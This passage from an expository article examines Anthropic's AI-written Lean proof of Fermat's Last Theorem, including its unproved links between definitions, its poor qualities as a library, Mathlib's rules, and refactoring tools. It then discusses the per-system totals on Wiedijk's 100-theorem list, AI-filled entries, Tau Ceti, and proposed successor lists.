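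The curve E with equation y² + y = x³ − x² satisfies both definitions. Its point counts match the coefficients of the form of level 11 at every prime other than 11, which is what Lean's definition asks for. For the geometric definition, one needs a map from X₀(11), which is itself an elliptic curve, with the equation

y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20.

Modulo 2 the last two terms disappear and the equation becomes that of E, so the two curves have the same number of points. Both also have five points modulo 3. The counts agree because E has five rational points of finite order, and dividing E by the group they form gives a map from E to X₀(11). Every such map between elliptic curves has a companion in the opposite direction, which here is the map from X₀(11) to E.

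For a general curve E, the theorem that leads from Lean's definition to the geometric one has a proof in four steps:

1. Replace f by a *newform* g, an eigenform that does not come from a lower level. It has the same coefficients as f at all but finitely many primes. Since those coefficients are whole numbers, all the coefficients of g are.
2. Use a construction by Eichler and Shimura to obtain an elliptic curve A as a quotient of the Jacobian of X₀(M), where M is the level of g. The point counts of A match the coefficients of g.
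3. E and A now have the same point counts at all but finitely many primes. By the isogeny theorem, which Faltings proved in 1983, there is a nonconstant map from A to E. (For semistable curves, an older theorem of Serre's is enough.)
4. Combine the maps from X₀(M) to its Jacobian, from there to A, and from A to E.

Another theorem, by Henri Carayol, shows that M is the conductor of E. Asher did not find a theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. The agents built modular curves and their Jacobians, which step 2 needs, but this route to FLT does not require the isogeny theorem, so the missing connection does not affect the proof. It would matter to a number theorist who needs the map itself, for example to construct rational points on E.

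There is a similar gap for mod p representations. The paper requires the curve's representation to be isomorphic to one that comes from an eigenform. Lean's `ModularRepOfLevel`, which applies only to Frey curves, requires the eigenform's coefficients to agree with the point counts modulo 𝔪, a maximal ideal containing p in the ring of algebraic integers. Working modulo 𝔪 extends congruence modulo p to coefficients that are not whole numbers, since a whole number lies in 𝔪 exactly when p divides it.

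Deriving an isomorphism from these congruences requires two standard facts. Every matrix in the representation is the image of some Frobenius element, and for odd p the traces of the matrices determine an irreducible two-dimensional representation. The agents proved a version of the first fact on day 1, and one agent used the second in its reasoning on day 7. The missing argument is therefore probably short, but Asher's audit did not include a Lean proof of it.

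### The code as a library

Months before the FLT run, the Lean community discussed what an AI-written library would be like. In the February thread *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AI systems would add whatever they could prove, and asked what exactly would go wrong. He expected proofs ten times as long as an expert's, pointless definitions and hard-to-maintain code, but perhaps also a complete proof of the main theorem.

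Joseph Myers replied that the factor of ten might apply at every level. If the proofs, the supporting lemmas and the larger theories were each ten times too long, a proof with n levels would be 10ⁿ times too long. Anatole Dedecker had trouble imagining that AI could prove anything without Mathlib's careful design, and expected AI to struggle with its own definitions.

The FLT proof contradicts the stronger forms of both objections. The agents built many layers of theory on their own definitions and completed the proof. If the literature they formalized comes to 4,000 pages, their code has about 2,600 lines per page without the generated boilerplate, compared with about 800 for Avigad's team on the last part of the prime number theorem. This comparison is rough, since the agents skipped many pages they did not need, but it suggests that their lines per page were higher by a factor nearer to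 three or ten than to a thousand.

As a library, though, the code has most of the faults that Buzzard listed. Many of them come from the way Prove2Me divided the work into cards. The cards' separate statements and proofs make up 59,022 of the 60,474 files. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, found that the median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib, and thinks the division into cards is the likely reason.

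An agent could use another card's theorem, but not the small lemmas inside its proof, so agents kept proving the same lemmas. According to Anthropic's published assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. In Mathlib, improving that lemma would take only one change.

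Another 31% of the code, by bytes, is generated text at the top of files. The tactic `simp` uses every suitable fact that the imported files have marked for it, so a new fact in one file can make a proof in another fail. The generated text turns off many of these facts so that the set available to each proof stays the same. This protects a proof while thousands of others are changing, but anyone who reads or reuses the proof has to deal with an unusual version of Lean's automation.

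Lean normally stops processing a proof that takes too much computation. The FLT project allows 20 times the usual limit by default, and about 11,700 files set their own limits, which go up to 2,000 times the usual one or remove it entirely. Mathlib has five comparable settings, each for a single theorem or definition. The project has about six times as many lines of code as Mathlib and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so an average line takes about three times as long. A full build occupies 96 cores for almost six hours. An eight-core laptop would need about three days, assuming it had enough memory.

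Updating the code is also a lot of work. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) changed, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. At ten minutes per repair, one person would need about 24 working weeks, and a new version of Lean comes out about every month.

People wouldn't have to do this by hand. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's next model produced a machine-checkable proof of FLT in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time the August run took. If new proofs can be produced that quickly, replacing an old one may be easier than maintaining it. A library is harder to replace, because other projects depend on the exact form of its definitions and theorems.

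### Mathlib's rules

According to Claude's assessment, Mathlib's automatic checks would find violations of its rules on file and line length, file headers, explanations of definitions and major theorems, and limits on computation. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, while Mathlib itself has two such files. The published code has no comments. Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, before the release. Many names are machine-made, so a reader can't guess what a lemma is for.

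An AI system could fix most of this formatting. Satisfying Mathlib's preference for proving a theorem once, in general form, would be harder, because somebody would have to replace the narrow statements and prove more. Mathlib also requires contributors to disclose their use of language models and says it is "essential that you understand all the content written by an AI", but nobody understands 13 million lines of code.

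Even if someone did, Mathlib's reviewers could not keep up. In mid-2026 more than 2,600 submissions were waiting for review. Best and colleagues averaged about 15 lines per submission when they moved parts of their regular-primes project into Mathlib. At that rate the FLT code, excluding its generated boilerplate, would take 700,000 submissions.

Mathlib could use the theory that the agents had to build, including Hecke algebras, modular curves and their Jacobians, Néron models, finite flat group schemes and the Galois representations of eigenforms. Claude recommended that people develop these subjects for Mathlib themselves and consult its files as worked examples, without copying them. The code also covers Tate curves, a part of the theory of elliptic curves that Buzzard said in February he needed and AI might be able to supply. Even an ugly proof, if complete, helps someone write a better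 version, because it shows that the definitions work and which lemmas the proof needs.

The code comes with a written walk-through and a document explaining how strong a version of each named theorem was proved. Anthropic also supplied web pages for browsing the proof, which Buzzard found easier to use than Lean because Lean is slow to jump between files in a project of this size.

### What mathematicians gain from it

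Buzzard thinks the work adds essentially nothing to what people know about FLT, because the agents followed the early literature and he found nothing new in the argument. He considers it much more informative about autoformalization. On Xena he predicts that AI will formalize new research as it appears and flag incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, the large area of number theory that includes the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. He also hopes to learn what papers really assume when they rely on results "known to the experts".

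FLT was a favourable case for this, however, because number theorists had studied the proof for three decades and the agents could work from a survey that organizes the whole argument. They would have much less to follow for an unwritten result that only a few experts know. The agents also proved narrow versions of the theorems, so their proof would not have revealed an error in Ribet's or Mazur's general theorem if it lay in a case that FLT does not use. To check the literature in Buzzard's sense, AI systems will have to prove the theorems as the papers state them.

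Buzzard's project still has to deliver the additions to Mathlib and the guide to the modern proof that he promised his funder. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture given about a week after the announcement, also reports his point that the machine took a different route and left work to do. The project might be able to use one part of the Anthropic code fairly directly. It currently assumes Mazur's general torsion theorem. The agents did not prove that theorem, but they proved the consequence the project needs, that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible. Buzzard would have to decide whether he wants such a large and awkward dependency in a project that people are supposed to read.

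In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic emphasizes the value of formal proofs for refereeing. A prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs of the theorem in its first year. In 1993, a reviewer's question exposed the gap in Wiles's proof only after two months of intensive checking. If Wiles had been formalizing his proof, the missing bound would have remained as a `sorry`, and he would have known exactly where the problem was. Anthropic expects formal proofs to commonly accompany papers, and thinks they may be the only feasible way to keep up with proofs by AI.

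This would spare referees the most tedious part of their work, but they would still have to judge whether a result is new and interesting, confirm that the formal statement matches the paper, and check the references. For example, an author who cited the Anthropic code for "Ribet's theorem" might need a case that the code does not cover, and Lean would report an error only if the author's own proof was also formal. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand.

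Some mathematicians are unhappy for other reasons. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard writes that he is extremely excited about the future of mathematics, but that many colleagues seem upset by what AI can now do. He compares their reactions to the stages of grief. His post covers AI in mathematics generally. Formalization is probably one of the less upsetting uses, because few people enjoyed writing thousands of lines about inequalities.

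### Shorter and more readable proofs

Other critics want a better proof of FLT. Several commentators on the announcement asked Anthropic to shorten the code, and one thought the real victory would come when Mathlib accepted it. In the February thread, Andrew Yang, who worked on the regular-primes project, had already asked what a proof is worth if nobody can read or maintain it and nobody doubts the theorem. Buzzard answered that such proofs could be a step towards theorems that people cannot prove and that Mathlib cannot yet state. This answer applies better to new theorems than to FLT, whose proof few people doubted.

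AI can also shorten proofs, because Lean checks whether each shorter proof is still correct. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a proof, searches for useful library facts and proposes replacements. The system keeps a replacement only if it improves a combined measure of length and checking time and every required version of Lean accepts it. A simpler program then makes further small cuts. On 60 test problems, the final proofs passed all 127 required checks, each of which tested one proof in one version of Lean. Testing against several versions should also make later updates easier.

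Anthropic has had much more success shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, it used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, a reduction of 99.6%, within about a week of the announcement. The same ratio would leave about 57,000 lines for FLT. This is probably too optimistic, since the proof of FLT draws on thousands of pages of theory and Best and colleagues needed about 10,000 lines for the regular primes alone. But a proof a tenth as long as the present one seems easily achievable, because so much of the code is duplicated or generated.

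A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to read. The quickest way to shorten a Lean proof is often to replace several understandable steps with one powerful tactic, which teaches the reader less. Systems like the one by Milikic and colleagues are safe because they leave theorem statements unchanged, but this also means they can't generalize a theorem about Frey curves to all elliptic curves or replace a clumsy definition that thousands of files use. *Lean Census* (2026), a statistical analysis of Lean code by AI, cites other tools such as Proof-Refactor, which reorganizes generated proofs into modules, and ProofJudge, which uses a language model to assess their quality.

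People can also guide the design from the start. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers and initially produced about 3.2 million lines of Lean. The paper recommends expert help with choosing definitions, reviewing statements and organizing the code. In the FLT run, people left all of this to the agents. The agents still proved FLT, but the result could have been more useful to other number theorists if an expert had insisted on a general version of Ribet's theorem at the beginning, though the run would have taken longer.

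## What a full list measures, and what could replace it

Someone choosing between Isabelle and Mizar needs each system's own total, because the combined 100% on Wiedijk's page doesn't distinguish between them. The two totals have grown at very different speeds.

### The totals of each proof assistant

| Proof assistant | April 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 86 | 87 | – | 95 |
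| Isabelle | 83 | 89 | – | 95 |
| Lean | 29 | 76 | 82 | 83 |
| Rocq | 70 | – | – | 80 |
| Metamath | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Mizar | 69 | – | 71 | 71 |
| ACL2 and nqthm | 18 | 44 | – | 48 |
| ProofPower | 43 | – | – | 43 |
| PVS | 22 | – | – | 26 |
| Imandra | – | – | – | 20 |
| Megalodon | – | – | – | 12 |
| Naproche | – | – | – | 10 |
| NuPRL and MetaPRL | 8 | – | – | 8 |

The 2020 figures and the Metamath row come from Wheeler. The other 2023 figures come from the ACL2 slides titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems* and the Lean community's page for Lean 3. Those for 2025 come from Mizar's page on the list, dated June, and a November copy of the Lean community's newer page. The last column comes from Wiedijk's page.

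Lean's figure is already out of date. Wiedijk orders the proof assistants by their totals, and the 1 November revision of *Formalizing 100 Theorems* lists Lean first. Lean must therefore have at least 95 entries, a gain of twelve or more in about five weeks.

In November 2025 Lean still lacked eighteen theorems, including FLT, according to *Missing theorems from Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems*. More than half were about geometry, including the theorems of Pascal, Desargues, Ceva, Morley and Pick. By November 2026 Lean had at least twelve of the seventeen besides FLT. Some of these proofs may have existed before they appeared on Wiedijk's page, since he has to hear about a proof before he can add it.

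The gaps in the other proof assistants don't follow the difficulty of the theorems. Isabelle has no proof of the insolvability of higher degree equations. Rocq has the Four Color Theorem but lacks the prime number theorem. Mizar has Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a serious result in topology, but not the formula for sums of kth powers. Mizar lacks 29 entries and Metamath lacks 26, with 22 missing from both, so together they have only 78.

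A system's total can also stay the same while people keep proving theorems in it. Metamath has had 74 entries since 5 April 2020, when Glauco Siliprandi proved that e is transcendental. Since then, Jim Kingdon and others have been re-proving entries in Metamath's intuitionistic database. Kingdon added quadratic reciprocity in September 2025, which was new to that database but didn't change Metamath's total.

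Some rows combine different systems. Isabelle's proof about the continuum hypothesis is in Isabelle/ZF, while the library of analysis is in Isabelle/HOL. Paulson pointed out when announcing the proof that the two systems are independent. A user of one can't simply import a theorem from the other. The ACL2 row also includes a proof of Ramsey's theorem in nqthm, ACL2's predecessor.

### Entries that AI filled in

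Besides FLT, Wiedijk's page credits AI with the HOL Light entries for the continuum hypothesis and Green's theorem. AI also produced Lean's version of Green's theorem, although the page credits that version to "the Tau Ceti contributors".

Green's theorem relates an integral around the border of a region to an integral over its interior:

∮ (P dx + Q dy) = ∬ (∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y) dx dy.

If P = −y and Q = x on the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the integrand on the right side of the equation is 1 + 1 = 2. The square has area 1, so the right side is 2. The left side is also 2, because the anticlockwise integral is 0 along the bottom and left edges and 1 along each of the right and top edges.

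Textbooks usually prove Green's theorem for simple shapes and then cut a complicated region into such shapes. The two integrals along an edge shared by neighbouring pieces cancel because they run in opposite directions. Formalizing this requires describing which way each piece of border runs and which side the region is on. In *An Isabelle/HOL Formalisation of Green's Theorem*, Abdulaziz and Paulson avoided the cancellation with a new proof, based on when two paths are equivalent. Theirs was the first formalization of the theorem.

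An AI that fills such a gap today can therefore start from a complete formal proof in another language, which is more detailed than any textbook. For example, people had already formalized the continuum hypothesis in both Lean and Isabelle. The HOL Light entries are impressive, but the existing formal proofs made them easier targets than FLT. Because of these entries, a gap in the table, which used to suggest that a library lacked something important, may now mean only that nobody has used an AI to formalize the theorem.

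Tau Ceti is a library of mathematics in which AI writes all the Lean code. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched it in July 2026. According to their document *Tau Ceti*, people write roadmaps that set out what to formalize and in what order, and other people review them. AI agents then write the definitions and proofs and submit them. Contributors therefore plan the mathematics or run agents, and they generally pay for their agents' output themselves.

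Other AI systems review each submission using instructions people wrote. The reviewers look for wrong or vacuous statements and for what the project calls "pushing around the lump in the carpet". They also judge whether a theorem is general enough, whether it duplicates something and whether its name makes sense. A submission may add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file may have at most 1,250.

The project built a system to start these reviews automatically but has switched it off for now. People run the reviews from the command line instead, and contributors can use their own subscriptions to do so.

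These rules address many of the faults in the FLT code. Narrow theorems, repeated lemmas and machine-made names should fail review if the reviewing AI applies the rules correctly. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative concede that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They expect trust to grow as agents prove further theorems that depend on those definitions. This plan is sensible, but a mistake that affects only a rare case could go unnoticed for a long time.

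### Faults of the list

Lean users complained about the list well before it was complete. In *lots of theorems* (Barton, 2020), a discussion thread that ran until 2023, Buzzard objected that people had already formalized the vast majority of the entries, which gave "a very misleading impression" of how much remained to be done. He also called the inclusion of Fermat's Last Theorem a joke. That theorem has since been formalized, but his main objection is stronger now that the list is complete.

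Each theorem counts once, however hard it is. Entry 85, the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, adds as much to the score as the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. The rule has a short proof. Since 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so does every power of 10, and a number therefore has the same remainder as its digit sum.

The entries also overlap. Entry 56, the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, states that eᵃ is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic number a. Taking a = 1 gives entry 67, that e is transcendental. The theorem also gives entry 53, that π is transcendental, because if π were algebraic, iπ would be too, and e^(iπ) would be transcendental, but it equals −1. A proof of entry 56 can therefore count toward three entries. Similarly, the law of cosines gives the Pythagorean theorem when the angle is 90 degrees.

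Hardly anything on the list is modern. Its main results from after 1950 are the independence of the continuum hypothesis, the Four Color Theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the friendship theorem (if every two people in a finite group have exactly one common friend, then someone is friends with everyone else). A formal library could prove nearly all the entries without defining the objects that number theorists, geometers or topologists use every day.

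The list also doesn't measure mathematics outside its scope. ACL2's users mostly prove that hardware designs are correct, and the ACL2 slides quote a disclaimer to this effect, so ACL2's modest score is a poor guide to its value to a chip designer.

People disagreed about the list's lack of formal statements. Joseph Myers complained that names like "The Partition Theorem" are obscure and that some entries are borderline between a theorem and a definition. Mario Carneiro replied that, as he remembered it, Wiedijk had left out the statements on purpose. Choosing one is part of the challenge, and Carneiro compared the results to a Rorschach test for the library. For example, Mizar measures angles in one direction all the way around, so its Pythagorean theorem has to allow a right angle to be either π/2 or 3π/2. Isabelle's version uses no angles and instead requires a product of vectors to equal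 0.

Carneiro has a point if readers compare the statements side by side. But readers who see only the totals learn nothing from the variety, and two proof assistants with the same score may have been used to prove rather different things.

### The theorems Wiedijk's readers missed

Wiedijk keeps a second list at the bottom of his page, with 41 theorems whose absence people have complained about. Some were too new for a ranking from 1999, such as the Green–Tao theorem on arithmetic progressions of primes. Others are basic results every student learns, such as the Heine–Borel theorem.

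Wiedijk keeps no tally for these. At least twelve have formal proofs that are easy to trace:

| Theorem | Proof assistant | Who formalized it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan curve theorem | HOL Light | Thomas Hales |
| Heine–Borel theorem | Metamath | Jeff Madsen |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | Rocq | Gonthier and colleagues |
| Every vector space is free (has a basis) | Metamath | Mario Carneiro |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light, with a part in Isabelle | Hales and colleagues |
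| Hilbert basis theorem | Metamath | Stefan O'Rear |
| Stone–Weierstrass theorem | Metamath | Glauco Siliprandi |
| Cauchy's integral theorem, for simple domains | Lean | Mathlib contributors |
| Yoneda lemma | Agda | Emily Riehl |
| Gödel's second incompleteness theorem | Agda | Claude, directed by Thierry Coquand |
| Poincaré conjecture | Lean | People working with AI |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Lean | AI agents at Axiom |

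Well-known results in the libraries bring the number to at least twenty, or about half. Mathlib has Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and the fundamental theorems of Galois theory and of finite abelian groups. Isabelle has the residue theorem, the Riemann mapping theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem and the lower bound for sorting. Rocq has the Banach–Tarski paradox. So people had formalized plenty of harder mathematics while the main list was still incomplete, and none of it raised the score. Harrison's *The HOL Light theorem prover* lists the Jordan curve theorem and the Kepler project among HOL Light's applications, along with the verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel.

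The last item in the table is by far the largest. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. That is more than three times the length of the FLT proof, and roughly 2,900 lines per page of the original, which is close to the rough figure for FLT.

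Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Paulson had formalized it by hand in Isabelle years before. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, reports that Claude wrote a first proof in Agda and then a quite different one, modelled on the surprise examination puzzle.

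A number is *complex* if no program of length at most L prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed that, for a suitable L, a consistent theory cannot prove that any particular number is complex. If there are N programs of length at most L, then at least one of the N + 1 numbers from 0 to N is complex. If exactly one were, the theory could prove that the other N are not complex from the runs of the short programs that print them, and so prove that the last one is. Chaitin's theorem rules this out, so at least two are complex.

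If a theory could prove its own consistency, it could also prove the conclusion of this argument, that at least two numbers are complex. The same reasoning would then prove that at least three are complex, then four, and eventually more than N + 1, which is impossible.

Claude had to write its own small programming language for this, with a parser and a machine to run the programs. Coquand suggested how to prove that the machine works as intended. This expert help at a difficult point, which the FLT run did not have, probably made the work much cheaper.

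### What the list was good for

The best evidence that the list made people formalize more comes from Metamath. Wheeler writes that nobody made a significant effort to work through it in Metamath before 2014. According to the dates on Wheeler's page, Metamath's users had proved 19 of the theorems by the end of 2013, almost two decades after Megill's proof of Cantor's theorem. They proved 21 more in 2014 and 15 in 2015. Carneiro proved 29 of those 36, so the list's main effect in Metamath may have been to give one very productive person a set of targets. But most of this work went into the general library, where others could use it.

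ACL2 rose from 18 entries to 44 in about three years. The slides include the question "Why don't we just prove the theorems?" and sort the remaining 56 by subject. People who work mainly on hardware would probably not have formalized so much number theory without a list to complete.

In the Lean thread, Johan Commelin gave a better reason for outside targets than the score. Experts know what their library needs, so they tend to extend it in directions they already like, and a somewhat random list makes them try other things. He mentioned explicit computations, which Mathlib is famously bad at. The geometry missing from Lean in 2025 fits this argument, because Mathlib already covered advanced algebra without it. Alex Best was less convinced and preferred goals that make further results in their area possible.

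A fixed list also lets people compare proof assistants, since everyone attempts the same theorems. Commelin hoped such lists connect communities that otherwise have little to do with each other, though he admitted the effect is hard to measure. Someone who formalizes a theorem in Rocq can easily look up how it was stated in HOL Light through Wiedijk's links.

A target set in 1999 also has the advantage that nobody chose it to favour a particular program. Company announcements in 2026 were mostly about theorems the companies had picked themselves, but FLT had been on Wiedijk's page without a formal proof for two decades.

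### Longer lists and newer ones

Wiedijk has already started a successor, called "1000+ theorems", which draws on Wikipedia's list of theorems. Myers had suggested compiling a list of about this size with users of other proof assistants in August 2023. The new list includes libraries that are absent from the old one. For example, UniMath's *1000+ theorems* records the entries in an Agda library, including the Yoneda lemma and several fixed point theorems.

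A thousand theorems can show which areas of mathematics a library covers and which it doesn't. They are a weaker test of what AI can do, because many have published formal proofs that may be in a model's training data. *LiveLeanTriathlon*, a benchmark that takes some of its theorems from the project, leaves the proofs out of its public version for this reason. Cost is also no longer a great obstacle, so a high score may soon show mainly that somebody was willing to pay for it. The Vinogradov experiment cost about $600 in subscriptions, and at that rate a thousand theorems of similar difficulty would cost about $600,000.

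Oliver Knill, a mathematician at Harvard, wrote the list of "fundamental theorems" that started the Lean thread. It covers many areas, with a short explanation of each theorem, and one version has 272 theorems. Barton wished the old list had looked like Knill's, and Buzzard thought the first challenge would be to *state* 90% of Knill's theorems in Lean. A count of correct statements would be informative even without proofs. By 2024, Isabelle had roughly 57 of the 172 theorems in an earlier version, according to a quick count. Commelin began preparing a Lean web page for the list in 2023, but that thread has no total for Lean.

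Knill's list would need some editing first. It includes both the pigeonhole principle and the Green–Tao theorem, and one entry is only a statement that there is no theorem about a certain fractal. Lean users also found a mistake in entry 37, Erdős's conjecture that a set of positive whole numbers contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions if the sum of 1/x over the set is infinite. The list had the sum of x instead.

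That version is easy to disprove. The powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on) have an infinite sum but contain no three-term arithmetic progression. If a < b < c were such a progression, c would equal 2b − a, which is less than 2b, but any power of 3 above b is at least 3b. Damiano Testa formalized most of this argument in the thread. The example makes Carneiro's preference for bare names look better, although a wrong statement is easier to correct when people can read it.

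*Top 100 Quantum Theorems* announces a list for quantum physics and quantum computing that originated at a meeting on Helgoland in summer 2025, held for the centenary of Werner Heisenberg's work there on quantum mechanics. The announcement credits Wiedijk's list with "excitement and healthy competition" and calls the new selection equally arbitrary. When it appeared, the first submissions were just arriving and the leaderboard was still to come. This list could be more revealing than another hundred theorems of pure mathematics, because formalizers would have to agree on definitions for a subject with much smaller libraries.

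Any fixed list may now fill up quickly. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, the best system had solved 45 problems in June 2026. By September the leader, Axiom's prover, had solved 264. The problem set had also grown, which keeps such a benchmark useful but means the June and September scores can't be compared directly.

Google DeepMind has moved from formalizing single theorems to whole papers. Its *Formal Papers* collection of AI formalizations shows each statement beside its source and lists "megatheorems" separately. Google DeepMind warns that people still have to check whether the formal statements match the papers. Without that check, a count of papers would be even harder to interpret than Wiedijk's 100.

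### Upkeep, reuse and readability

None of these lists shows whether a proof still works. In 2023 Myers suggested that several of Lean's entries, including the continuum hypothesis, deserved a red flag because their proofs were in separate Lean 3 projects and nobody had updated them. Commelin noticed that the community's page gave the false impression that all 76 of its entries were in Mathlib.

Carneiro considered this a serious weakness of Lean, since mathematics is supposed to "stay proved". Commelin agreed but said it should also "stay applicable", which conflicts with the first aim because it requires a library to change. Metamath changes so little that Wheeler can report that every listed proof passes the current checkers, while Lean improves quickly and breaks old code.

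Upkeep is the easiest of the three to measure. A successor list could give the date on which each proof last compiled with the current version of its proof assistant. Lean Pool, an archive for projects that don't fit into Mathlib, comes close to this by keeping 406 projects, about 14.9 million lines in total, working with the latest Mathlib. Tau Ceti checks for a new version of Mathlib every hour and uses AI agents to repair whatever broke. If this continues to work, upkeep could come to depend mostly on funding.

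Myers proposed a strict rule for reuse, under which a theorem would count only once the mathematics it depends on was properly part of a maintained library. The FLT proof would not count, and neither would most of the other very long proofs of 2026, so the old list would go back to 99 at best. This seems the right standard for a new list because it gives credit for a general version of Ribet's theorem that a number theorist can cite, but not for a version limited to Frey curves.

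Some of the people who built Lean's libraries think ignoring the difference could do harm. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but opposes calls to do everything as fast as possible. It warns that such an effort, if done badly, will at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage. A public score that counts only finished theorems encourages this kind of haste.

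Readability is harder to quantify. Lean's leaderboard explicitly leaves it out, along with reuse, and Tau Ceti leaves it to people and to libraries like Mathlib to make mathematics clear. One could ask mathematicians who don't know a proof to explain it after reading the code, but this takes time and the results would depend on which mathematicians were asked. Tau Ceti is testing a quicker method for judging its reviews, where people and AI systems compare two reviews of the same code and choose the better one. They could compare two formal proofs of one theorem in the same way, and Wiedijk's list already has up to a dozen proofs for each of the easy entries.
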